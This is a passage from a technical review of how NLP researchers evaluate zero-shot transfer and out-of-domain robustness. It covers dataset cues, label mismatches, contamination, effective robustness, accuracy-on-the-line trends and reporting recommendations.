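| SQuAD-hard (questions that simple rules cannot answer) | 92.5 | 1.3 |
| Reworded SQuAD questions | 92.6 | 1.4 |
| SQuAD questions reworded to mislead models | 85.9 | 8.1 |
| NewsQA | 66.6 | 24.9 |
| Natural Questions | 66.5 | 26.4 |
| Quoref (questions that depend on what pronouns and names refer to) | 64.1 | 27.7 |

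The drops range from 1.3 to 27.7 points and fall into two groups. Tests that keep SQuAD's passages and answers, including AddSent and AddOneSent, lower the best models' scores by less than 10 points. Tests with newly collected questions and passages lower them by about 25 points or more. Quoref tests more than a change of source, because its creators used a SQuAD-trained BERT model to reject questions that were too easy.

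These losses are also much larger than those on Miller and colleagues' new test sets, where BERT-large lost about 12 points on Reddit and Amazon. Unlike the questions in those test sets, the questions in NewsQA and Natural Questions came from people who had not read the passage.

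## Why zero-shot transfer is taken as evidence of generalisation

Researchers take the large losses from SQuAD to NewsQA and Natural Questions as evidence that a model has not learned to answer questions in general. They take T5's small loss from MNLI to SNLI as evidence that it has learned something about inference. Both conclusions depend on the same argument:

1. The claim is that the model has a skill, such as recognising entailment, and does not merely fit one dataset.
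2. The target dataset tests the same skill.
3. The target dataset lacks the source dataset's incidental cues.
4. The model has not trained on the target dataset.

If all this is true, success on the target supports the claim and failure counts against it.

Let H be the hypothesis that the model has the skill, and D the hypothesis that it only fits the source dataset. If the model does well on the target, Bayes' rule changes the odds between them as follows:

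$$\frac{P(H\mid \text{pass})}{P(D\mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(D)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid H)}{P(\text{pass}\mid D)}$$

Suppose 90% of models with the skill would pass a zero-shot transfer test, and 10% of those without it. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has the skill by 9, and a failure divides them by 9. If shared cues let 60% of the unskilled models pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If confusing labels instead make half of the skilled models fail, a failure cuts the odds by less than half. Real scores are a matter of degree, but shared cues and contamination still make success less informative, while mismatched labels and harder items make failure less informative.

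### Why the target must stay out of training

Fine-tuning on the target dataset would make it in-domain data. The model could learn that dataset's own cues and conventions, and nobody could tell how much of its score came from training on the source dataset.

Results in *Improving the Sample Efficiency of Prompt Tuning with Domain Adaptation* (Guo, Li and Yu, 2022) show that a few dozen examples can be enough to cause this problem. The researchers trained T5-large on MNLI by prompt tuning and tested it on SICK and SNLI. In some runs, they also used eight labelled target pairs per class for training and another eight per class for choosing the model.

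| Training data | Method | Accuracy on SICK | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Written instruction only | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| 24 target pairs | Prompt tuning | 61.5% | 34.6% |
| 24 target pairs | Prompt tuning and fine-tuning of the whole model | 71.3% | 38.6% |
| MNLI | Prompt tuning | 51.8% | 79.2% |
| MNLI, then 24 target pairs | Prompt tuning | 72.9% | 78.8% |

After training on MNLI and 24 SICK pairs, the model scored 72.9% on SICK. A model trained on the SICK pairs without MNLI reached 71.3%, although it needed full fine-tuning. The 72.9% is therefore almost useless as evidence of what MNLI taught the model, and only the zero-shot score of 51.8% measures that.

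Training on the same number of SNLI pairs made no difference to the MNLI-trained model, and models not trained on MNLI did little better than guessing on SNLI. MNLI and SNLI define their labels in nearly the same way, so the model probably learned little from the extra pairs. From the SICK pairs, it may have learned SICK's notion of contradiction, the dataset's surface patterns, or both.

Training on even unlabelled target text can change the result. Guo and colleagues also report "zero-shot" scores for methods that train on the target's sentences with the labels removed, but these scores measure domain adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer. One of these methods, which encourages the model to represent source and target text alike, scored 61.9% on SICK, ten points more than ordinary prompt tuning, but 72.4% on SNLI, seven points less.

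### Labels that do not match

Two datasets can test the same skill and still score it differently. RTE has two labels where MNLI has three, so evaluators usually merge neutral and contradiction into non-entailment. Consider an invented model tested on 300 pairs:

| Correct label | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Neutral | 10 | 60 | 30 |
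| Contradiction | 5 | 25 | 70 |

With three labels, the model gets 80 + 60 + 70 = 210 of the 300 pairs right, or 70%. Merging neutral and contradiction into one label raises its accuracy to 265 out of 300, or 88%, without changing any prediction, because the 55 pairs on which it confused the two now count as right.

If this model scored 80% on RTE, it would be doing eight points worse than on its own test data, where it scores 88% with merged labels. It would appear to be doing ten points better if the RTE result were compared with its 70% score on the unmerged labels. Evaluators should therefore merge the labels on both datasets and allow for label proportions, as with SNLI and SICK.

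The number of labels can also affect which datasets researchers consider difficult. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an MNLI-trained T5-large on several datasets they were considering for BOSS, a benchmark of difficult transfer tests. The model scored 77.6% on BioNLI and 75.7% on DocNLI, which have two labels, and 63.4% on CommitmentBank, which has three. The researchers left out BioNLI and DocNLI because the model's score dropped too little on them, but these datasets may have seemed easier partly because they have one label fewer.

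Datasets can use the same three labels with different meanings. In one SICK pair, a young child is running over fallen leaves in one sentence and lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves in the other. BERT, trained on SNLI, predicted contradiction, but SICK's label is neutral.

Researchers could measure how much such disagreements matter by rescoring SICK with neutral and contradiction merged. BERT's answer about the child would then count as right, and any remaining gap would come from errors about entailment. Some of these errors would remain, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that BERT predicted contradiction for "The man is being knocked off of a horse" and "Someone is falling off a horse".

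The neutral label covers different kinds of sentences in SNLI and CommitmentBank. SNLI's annotators usually made a hypothesis neutral by adding a plausible detail. CommitmentBank's hypotheses are clauses from the premise, so they cannot add anything, and neutral means that the speaker leaves open whether the clause is true. For example, "the bridge was safe" is neutral given the premise "She asked whether the bridge was safe."

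T5-large scored 47.6% on CommitmentBank after prompt tuning on SNLI, compared with 55.4% before any training. Guo and colleagues link this drop to vocabulary, because the text of SNLI's neutral pairs resembles CommitmentBank's entailed pairs more than its neutral ones. The datasets also define neutral differently, which is another plausible cause. But the drop may be due to chance, because the test set has only 56 pairs and each score has a standard error of almost seven points.

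### Answers of different lengths

In question answering, the corresponding problem is deciding where an answer begins and ends. SQuAD and Natural Questions had different annotators and instructions, so a model trained on one may learn to mark shorter or longer spans than the other's annotators did. Token F1 then gives a correct answer only partial credit, as in the example of the monsoon trough.

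If the model's answer lies inside a reference k times as long, precision is 1 and recall is 1/k, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{1+k}$$

If every reference were twice as long as the model's correct answer, an F1 of 87.8 would fall to about 58.5, coincidentally close to the 59.4 that BERT scored on Natural Questions after training on SQuAD. This assumption is extreme, and exact match would then be close to zero. Reporting both scores therefore makes such length mismatches easy to detect. If exact match falls much further than F1, as it did for XLNet on the *New York Times*, wrong answer boundaries are a likely cause.

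### Cues that the two datasets share

SNLI and MNLI are a poor pair for testing whether a model relies on annotation artifacts. Annotators wrote both datasets' hypotheses in the same way, and negation is a cue for contradiction in both. A model that relies on "nobody" or "never" can therefore do well on either.

Cues in the hypothesis alone could explain some of the lower transfer scores. BiLSTM-max, trained on SNLI, scored 55.7% on MNLI. Poliak and colleagues' classifier, trained on MNLI without the premises, scored 55.5%. BiLSTM-max's score is therefore no evidence that it compared the premise with the hypothesis. BERT's score of 75.5% is better evidence, because it must have used something other than these cues on at least a fifth of the pairs.

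In 2018, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis raised the opposite possibility, that SNLI and MNLI have different artifacts, which make transfer harder. Both effects may occur at once, in which case a transfer score gives only the net effect. Negation would help a model on both datasets, but "sleeping" is a useful cue for contradiction in SNLI's photo captions and probably not in MNLI's government documents.

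Researchers can measure the cues that the source and target datasets share by training a hypothesis-only classifier on the source and testing it on the target. When Nie and colleagues trained one on SNLI and MNLI and tested it on ANLI, it scored no better than chance. Success on ANLI therefore can't come from the hypothesis cues that this classifier learned. It could still come from shortcuts that involve the premise, such as word overlap, which require a different baseline to detect.

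SQuAD and Natural Questions may also share a shortcut. Chen and Durrett tested a simpler version of their model that matched each part of a question to the passage separately. It matched the part with the question word to text containing the answer for 85.8% of SQuAD questions and 65.9% of Natural Questions. The full model, which also required the parts to match nearby text, did no better, with 84.7% and 65.8%. On passages with AddSent's misleading sentences, however, the full model reached 49.5%, compared with 45.0% for the simpler version.

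This suggests that a single local match is enough for many questions in both datasets, so a model that relies on local matching could transfer fairly well. However, the evidence is indirect because BERT processes the whole question before matching begins, so its representation of one part already contains information about the others.

SICK has much weaker hypothesis cues, because its annotators judged ready-made pairs, but it also has a narrower definition of contradiction. Target datasets that define a label the same way often come from the same writing procedure, and changing the procedure tends to change the definition too. Testing on both SNLI and SICK partly solves this problem, because success on SICK is unlikely to come from shared writing habits, and failure on SNLI can't come from a narrower definition of contradiction.

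### Contamination of the target

A model may have seen the target dataset during pretraining, even if the dataset was kept out of fine-tuning. This risk was small for BERT, since books and Wikipedia are unlikely to contain labelled NLI pairs, but it is greater for models pretrained on large collections of web pages. Yuan and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain which datasets are out-of-domain for such models. In their view, only data released after a model's pretraining ended provide a confirmed distribution shift.

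The effect of contamination depends on what the training data contained. An MNLI premise in its original document does not reveal the label, because annotators wrote a hypothesis for each label for every premise. Training on the premise and hypothesis together may make them easier to process, but only the labelled item reveals the label. In question answering, the source text is a more serious problem because it may contain the answer, so a model that has memorised the article may not need the passage.

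Suppose a model has memorised the labels of a share c of the test items and has accuracy a on the rest. Its score is c + (1 − c)a, which is c(1 − a) higher than a. If c is 4% and a is 60%, memorisation adds 1.6 percentage points. This is too little to explain most large differences between models, but it can change which of two models with similar scores ranks higher.

In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched pretraining data, asked models to guess hidden words and measured the probability of rare words. All three checks detect familiar text rather than memorised labels, and the first two can give false positives. A search must use long sequences of words, because a sentence like "The man is asleep" appears in any large collection of text. In their first hidden-word test, a model recovered 43–70% of the hidden words in sentence-pair tasks, but mostly by copying them from the other sentence.

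Source texts turned up far more often than test items. Most premises in ANLI's first round had matches, but very few long hypotheses did. New test items are a more reliable solution because they rule out memorisation even when the pretraining data are not public.

### Harder items or poorer transfer

A model trained on SNLI can lose points on MNLI simply because MNLI is harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, generalise the comparison with a target-trained model by defining two drops:

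- The source drop is the model's score on its own domain minus its score on the target.
- The target drop is the score of a model trained on the target minus the transferred model's score there.

If S is the source and T the target, and A_{S→T} is the score after training on S and testing on T, then

$$\underbrace{A_{S\to S}-A_{S\to T}}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{A_{T\to T}-A_{S\to T}}_{\text{target drop}} + \underbrace{A_{S\to S}-A_{T\to T}}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

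Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary domains, on which models trained in-domain score 90, 80 and 70:

| Shift | Source score | Transfer score | Target-trained score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The model trained on A loses 15 points on both B and C, but it does better on C than a model trained on C, so that loss is not a failure of transfer. The model trained on C scores 15 points higher on A than on C, but still lower than a model trained on A. The same calculation divides BERT's loss of 14.9 points from SNLI to MNLI into a target drop of 8.5 points and a difference in difficulty of 6.4.

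If every domain is both a source and a target, the average source drop equals the average target drop. The distinction between them matters for individual pairs, especially when researchers choose a target because it is hard. Calderon and colleagues studied more than 14,000 shifts in seven tasks and found that large source drops often occur because the target domain is harder. They conclude that robustness problems are generally milder than tests like HANS suggest.

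That conclusion applies best to mild shifts. The domains tested were MNLI's five training genres for NLI and six topics within SQuAD 2.0 for question answering. The domains within each task share a collection procedure, so the experiments could not reveal the losses that a new procedure causes.

The target-trained model is not a neutral standard either. It can learn the target's artifacts and conventions, which raises its score and makes the transferred model look worse by comparison. If the target has little training data, the opposite happens. Human scores avoid both problems, provided the people receive clear instructions and some practice. Used together, the two controls can separate several causes of a low transfer score:

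| Human score | Target-trained model | Likely cause of a low transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The source data did not teach the skill, conventions or cues that the target requires |
| High | Low | The items are hard for this kind of model even with suitable training data |
| Low | High | The labels follow habits that a model can learn from examples but people cannot infer from the instructions |
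| Low | Low | Many items are ambiguous or have wrong answers |

The first row still leaves several explanations open. Researchers then need to check the labels and cues as well.

### Which targets are fair

A target dataset may also require something that the source data could not have taught. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient to support the required generalisation. They built difficult artificial NLI datasets that provably meet this condition. Standard neural models still failed, so unfair tests cannot fully explain poor generalisation. Only models designed to combine the premise and hypothesis step by step did well, and even these made some errors.

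The condition is hard to apply to pretrained models, because they may have learned in pretraining what the fine-tuning data lack. Chen and Durrett instead used their judgement to choose target datasets on which a SQuAD-trained model might "at least behave credibly", and excluded HotpotQA and DROP as unrealistic targets.

Whether a target dataset is fair depends on the claim being tested. Excluding DROP is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model applies what it learned from SQuAD, since SQuAD rarely requires arithmetic. But if the claim is that the model understands what it reads, failure on DROP is relevant, since a person who understood the passage could usually answer the questions.

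The case for excluding HotpotQA is weaker. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on SQuAD and tested it on several datasets. They also measured how similar each dataset's passages were to SQuAD's by converting the passages to vectors and comparing their averages. A similarity of 100 means the average vectors point in the same direction.

| Target | Similarity to SQuAD | F1 | Included in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
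| AdversarialQA | 96.3 | 51.2 | Yes |
| TriviaQA | 75.7 | 73.2 | No |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | No |
| HotpotQA | 73.0 | 74.1 | No |
| SearchQA | 69.2 | 37.5 | Yes |
| NewsQA | 52.0 | 63.8 | Yes |
| Miller and colleagues' new test sets | 42.8 | 89.0 | No |

T5 scored almost ten points higher on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, which Chen and Durrett kept. The two datasets are about equally similar to SQuAD. HotpotQA's questions were meant to require combining two paragraphs, but a model may be able to answer many of them by simpler matching.

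The table also shows that similar passages don't guarantee good transfer. Miller and colleagues' passages are the least similar to SQuAD's, yet T5 scored highest on them. Its second-lowest score was on AdversarialQA, which uses SQuAD's own passages. How people wrote the questions seems to matter more than what the passages are about.

For BOSS, Yuan and colleagues chose targets in almost the opposite way from Chen and Durrett. They preferred datasets unlike the source and, among these, the ones on which the model's performance dropped most. They rejected SNLI partly because it was too similar to MNLI, but made an exception for WANLI, which is much more similar, because its creators had based it on MNLI.

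Choosing target datasets on which a model should perform reasonably well favours small drops in performance, while choosing those with the largest drops guarantees large ones. Averaging over either selection therefore does not estimate how well models transfer in general. It would be fairer to define the skill being tested and decide which datasets require it before running any model.

### The conclusion that survives

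Good zero-shot transfer is evidence that a model has learned something useful beyond the source dataset, as long as shared cues and contamination cannot explain the score. Poor transfer is evidence that the model lacks part of the skill being tested if people do well on the same items, the labels or answers follow the same conventions, and the test is otherwise fair. Neither result can establish on its own whether the model has a general skill.

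The failures on Reddit and Amazon meet these conditions best, because the question-writing procedure stayed the same and people did almost as well there as on Wikipedia. The poor results on SICK are much weaker evidence, because its labels follow different conventions. BERT's transfer from SNLI to MNLI is moderately good evidence of successful generalisation, because BERT scored far higher than hypothesis cues alone could explain, though word overlap may still have helped.

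## Measuring robustness from in-domain and out-of-domain scores

Even when a transfer test is fair, its result depends on how researchers use the in-domain (ID) and out-of-domain (OOD) scores. They can report the OOD score alone, the drop from ID to OOD, or effective robustness, which is the model's OOD score minus the OOD score predicted from its ID score, using a trend fitted to other models. These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

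### Three measures from the same two scores

Suppose researchers have tested many ordinary models and found that their scores follow the line OOD = 0.5 × ID + 25. They then test three invented models:

| Model | ID score | OOD score | Drop | OOD score predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 18 | 70 | +2 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 16 | 65 | −1 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0 | 55 | +5 |

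B has a smaller drop than A, but A has a better OOD score and higher effective robustness. C has the smallest drop and the highest effective robustness of the three, but also the lowest in-domain and OOD scores.

The drop favours B over A because stronger models lose more on this particular trend. If the trend is OOD = m × ID + c, a model exactly on the line has a drop of

$$\text{ID} - \text{OOD} = (1-m)\,\text{ID} - c$$

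With m = 0.5 and c = 25, the expected drop is 20 points for a model that scores 90 in-domain and 15 for a model that scores 80. A lost two points less than expected, and B lost one point more. If m is above 1, the expected drop shrinks as in-domain scores rise, so comparing drops favours strong models instead. The two measures are certain to give the same ranking only if m is 1.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to separate robustness from general accuracy. They define it as

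$$\rho(f) = A_Q(f) - \beta\big(A_P(f)\big)$$

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy expected of a model with ID accuracy x. To estimate β, they used 78 image classifiers that had no special training for robustness. They then compared other models with this trend and found that most methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on new photographs. Training on much larger and more varied data sometimes did, though the gains were small.

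To deal with models like C, Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy minus that of the same model without the special training. For example, image classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately harmful changes to pixels averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but −8.5 points of relative robustness. The training had lowered their accuracy on both kinds of data, but accuracy on the shifted data fell less than the trend predicts.

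Some benchmarks rank models by relative drop, the share of the in-domain (ID) score that a model loses on out-of-domain (OOD) data. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2022) added 15 OOD test sets to the tasks in GLUE and ranked 19 fine-tuned language models this way. T5-small lost 18.6% of its ID score and came fifth, while ELECTRA-base lost 21.1% and came fifteenth. But ELECTRA-base had the higher average OOD score, 67.8 against 65.4.

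For someone choosing a model to use on Reddit posts, the raw OOD score on Reddit matters most. The drop is the amount by which the model's published ID score overstates its performance there. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a new training method improves transfer itself or only makes the model better overall.

### Fitting a trend to SQuAD and Amazon scores

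A straight line through raw scores can't be right everywhere, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100. Researchers therefore usually apply the probit transform to both scores before fitting the line. The transform, written Φ⁻¹, turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal distribution that has that proportion of the area to its left. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25, while a rise from 89% to 99% is 1.10.

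The table shows how the choice of trend affects effective robustness, using scores that Miller and colleagues collected on SQuAD and on questions about Amazon reviews. One trend is a straight line in raw F1, and the other is a straight line after the probit transform. Both pass through BiDAF and BERT-large, so these two models have an effective robustness of zero by construction.

| Reader | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Drop | Raw prediction | Probit prediction | Effective robustness (probit) |
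|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 0 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 | 18.7 | 65.1 | 64.0 | +0.1 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 | +0.4 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 0 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 84.3 | 85.4 | +0.3 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 84.6 | 85.9 | −4.2 |
| Human average | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 84.6 | 85.9 | +6.2 |

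The probit line predicts the scores of Jenga and the ELMo model to within half a point, while the raw line is about a point too high for both. The raw line would also predict a negative Amazon score for any model that scores below 42 on SQuAD.

The raw slope here is about 1.6, so the drop from SQuAD to Amazon shrinks as models improve. XLNet has a smaller drop than Jenga because its SQuAD score is higher. But XLNet scored about four points below the trend, while Jenga was almost exactly on it, so XLNet is the less robust of the two by this measure. People scored the same as XLNet on SQuAD and about six points above the trend on Amazon, so the trend these models follow is not a limit on how well a reader can do.

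### Accuracy on the line

Trends this regular are common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models and compared their ID and OOD accuracies after the probit transform. They fitted a line to the results and reported R², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. R² was 0.995 for a new version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, training time, amount of ID training data or regularisation moved models along the same line.

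This pattern, called accuracy-on-the-line, is surprising because older theory only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be. If the distributions differ a lot, the theory allows models with equal ID accuracy to have very different OOD accuracies.

*Accuracy on the Line* offers a simple mathematical model that produces a straight trend. There are two classes of points, spread evenly in every direction around the centres μ and −μ with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

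$$A_P = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the new distribution multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. (This β is a number, unrelated to the trend β(x) above.) Substituting the new centre and spread into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

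The final fraction measures how closely the random direction matches the direction of the classifier's weights. In a space with d dimensions, it is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. Because this is close to zero, we are left with a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier.

The argument requires the shift to be unrelated to the classifier, but many test sets used on language models don't meet this condition. The items in AddSent and ANLI were chosen because particular models got them wrong, so the shift depends on those models. Taori and colleagues found the expected effect in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one image classifier had mislabelled. Weaker classifiers scored close to chance on it, but above that classifier's level each extra point of ID accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so a single straight line would fit neither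 group. Pretraining can also break the condition, because the pretraining data may contain information about the new distribution.

Almost all of this evidence comes from images. For question answering, the best evidence is still the nearly linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found on their new SQuAD test sets.

### Estimating OOD scores without labels

Fitting a trend normally requires correct answers for the OOD data, which are expensive to collect. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it from unlabelled data. They measured agreement, the share of items on which two models give the same answer:

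$$\text{Agr}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=g(x)]$$

When the models' OOD accuracy was linear in their ID accuracy after the probit transform, the OOD agreement between pairs of models was also linear in their ID agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies were not linearly related, the agreements were not either. Researchers can therefore fit the agreement line and use it in place of the accuracy line.

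In an invented example, one pair of models agrees on 84.1% of ID items and 69.1% of OOD items, and another pair agrees on 93.3% and 81.6%. After the probit transform, the ID agreements are 1.0 and 1.5 and the OOD agreements are 0.5 and 0.9, which gives a line with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A model with an ID accuracy of 88.5% has a transformed score of 1.2. Its predicted OOD score is 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.66, which corresponds to an accuracy of 74.5%, and the prediction uses no OOD labels. In practice, researchers would use many more pairs and check that they fall close to a line.

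Baek and colleagues report an average error of no more than 2 percentage points on datasets where the pattern holds. But the slopes matched only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why they match.

Fine-tuned language models are a difficult case because copies of one pretrained model may make the same mistakes and agree too often. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ. They gave each copy different random initial weights in its output layer, showed it the training data in a different order, or trained it on a different random 10% of the data. The language models were GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, both small by current standards.

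The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score. The Amazon and Reddit columns cover models trained on SQuAD, and the SNLI column covers models trained on MNLI.

| What differed between copies | Amazon | Reddit | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of the output layer | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Sample of the training data | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

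Varying the output layer worked best on all three test sets. With the other methods, copies agreed on OOD items almost as often as on ID items, so the agreement line would make the models look more robust than they are. Saxena and colleagues also found that language models with different pretraining data can be combined in one estimate because they fell on the same lines.

Even the smallest of these errors limit what the method can detect. If the true score is 70, an error of 6.3% is about 4.4 points, which is acceptable for detecting a large failure on Amazon reviews. At the same score, the 11.7% error for SNLI is about 8 points, more than twice the 3.6 points that BERT lost between MNLI and SNLI. Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that all the models share. Two models that always followed the word-overlap heuristics would agree on every pair in HANS and get half of them wrong.

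### Where the trend weakens

Yang and colleagues conclude that in-domain and out-of-domain scores correlate in most GLUE-X tasks, but that the strength of the correlation depends on the datasets. This can be checked for three of the tasks using the raw published scores of their 19 fine-tuned models. QQP and MRPC are paraphrase tasks, and MRPC uses sentences from news articles.

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Range of ID scores |
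|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 0.96 | 81.9–89.5 |
| QQP | MRPC, Twitter | 0.51 | 88.6–90.6 |
| MRPC | QQP, Twitter | 0.36 | 84.5–92.6 |

The MNLI result is less impressive than it looks because one of its three test sets, the mismatched set, is so similar to the matched set that scores on the two are almost guaranteed to correlate strongly. Averaging the mismatched scores with those from the other two sets could hide a weak trend on SNLI or SICK.

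On MRPC, the trend is too weak to predict how well an individual model will do out-of-domain. ELECTRA-base scored two points higher than T5-small on MRPC's own data but 12 points lower out-of-domain. Yang and colleagues describe the MRPC correlation as inverse in one place and extremely weak in another, but their published scores have a positive correlation of about 0.6. On QQP, all the models scored within two points of each other in-domain, so small chance differences can easily hide any trend.

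Saxena and colleagues mention SearchQA, the dataset of *Jeopardy!* questions, as another case in which ID scores do not predict OOD scores.

HANS is the clearest example of a trend that holds across models but not across runs of one model. The pretrained models that did better on MNLI also did better on HANS, but the 100 runs of BERT with nearly equal MNLI scores differed widely on HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. Researchers who tested only the run that scored best on these pairs could have credited it with nearly 30 points of effective robustness that came from its random seed.

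On HANS, longer training moved BERT off the line rather than along it as in the image experiments, because BERT's HANS score kept rising after its MNLI score had levelled off.

*Accuracy on the Line* reports a similar failure in medical images. Models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital.

### When better ID scores mean worse OOD scores

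Models with higher ID performance sometimes have lower OOD performance. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) show this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, using several datasets that were not designed to produce the effect. As ID performance improves, gains in OOD performance may shrink and eventually turn into losses, so the model that does best out-of-domain may not have the highest ID accuracy.

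In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify one possible cause, which is wrong training labels combined with nuisance features (properties of the input unrelated to the task). To fit a wrong label, a model has to use something other than the real signal. Using nuisance features may reduce accuracy only a little in-domain but a lot when their values change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error of linear classifiers under these conditions.

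MNLI contains both strong surface cues and some wrong labels. The GLUE-X scores still show a strong positive trend for MNLI, so these two properties are evidently not enough by themselves to reverse the trend on every test set.

Teney and colleagues point out that researchers who choose checkpoints on ID validation data will necessarily miss the best OOD models wherever ID and OOD scores are inversely related, and so may never discover the inverse trend. Choosing checkpoints on the target dataset's labels would be worse, because the result would no longer measure zero-shot transfer. It is better to keep the ID-selected checkpoint as the main result and also publish the ID and OOD scores of all the others. Readers can then see any trade-off without mistaking the highest OOD score for a fair result.

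### How the trained layers change the slope

Most changes to training move image models along a fixed line relating in-domain and out-of-domain scores. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a change to training that alters the slope. They mainly study how training a language model to give, for instance, unsafe medical advice affects its advice on other subjects. To see whether their results apply to an ordinary task, they also fine-tuned the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B on 2,048 SQuAD questions.

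In each run, they trained only three neighbouring layers. They repeated this for different parts of the network and with learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². They then compared F1 on SQuAD's validation set with F1 on Miller and colleagues' new test sets and on XQuAD, which contains SQuAD questions and passages translated into other languages.

After the probit transform, 16 of the 22 fitted lines had an R² of at least 0.9. The slopes became shallower almost steadily as the trained layers moved from the input towards the output. With a steeper slope, each improvement on SQuAD comes with a larger improvement on the other datasets. Training the early layers therefore seems to teach the model something that transfers better, although OOD scores are higher only where the steeper line lies above the shallower one.

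The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and each test set has only 256 items. At a score of 80%, the standard error for 256 right-or-wrong answers is 2.5 points, and it should be roughly similar for F1. A high R² doesn't rule out this error, because every run is tested on the same questions. If the 256 Reddit questions are unusually hard by chance, all the Reddit scores will be too low but can still fall close to a line. The wide range of learning rates also makes a high R² easier to reach, since some runs probably hardly changed the model and others damaged it.

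A line that fits well may still predict badly for a new model. In the experiments on unsafe advice, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines to the results of four models and used those lines to predict the OOD results of a fifth. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, even though the lines fitted to all five models had an R² of at least 0.9. Effective robustness depends on this kind of prediction, so an apparent advantage of two or three points may only reflect error in the fitted line.

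### What a paper should report

A paper that claims better robustness should report the in-domain and out-of-domain scores of every model, because readers can use them to calculate the drop but can't work out the scores from the drop alone.

1. Results from several random seeds. The paper should give the number of runs, the mean and the spread for both ID and OOD scores. On HANS, where the standard deviation between runs can be 12 points, the mean of five runs still has a standard error of more than 5 points.
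2. Intervals for the measure being claimed. If the ID test set has n items, the OOD test set has k items and the trend has slope m, the standard error of effective robustness is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{A_Q(1-A_Q)}{k} + m^2\,\frac{A_P(1-A_P)}{n} + s^2}$$

   where s is the standard error of the trend's prediction. For model A in the invented example, with 1,000 items in each test set and a perfectly known trend, this is 1.5 points. A's effective robustness of +2 could easily be chance. With 10,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.5 points and the result would be convincing.
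3. Scores for each dataset. GLUE-X combines HANS and SciTail into one OOD score for models trained on RTE. A model could gain ten points on SciTail and lose ten on HANS without any change in this average.
4. The reference models behind the trend. The paper should list them, say how their developers trained them, and give the slope, intercept, scale and R² of the fit. Readers also need the range of ID scores, because a prediction for a model stronger than all the reference models is an extrapolation.

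The choice of reference models can determine the result. If the probit line for Amazon reviews passed through BiDAF and XLNet instead of BiDAF and BERT-large, BERT-large's effective robustness would rise from 0 to +3.8 and XLNet-123's from +0.3 to +4.4. Fitting many models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if most of them share an unusual feature. Taori and colleagues set a good example by fitting only standard models, repeating the fit on 1,000 resamples and plotting the uncertainty around the line.

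## How pretraining, training method and prompting affect transfer

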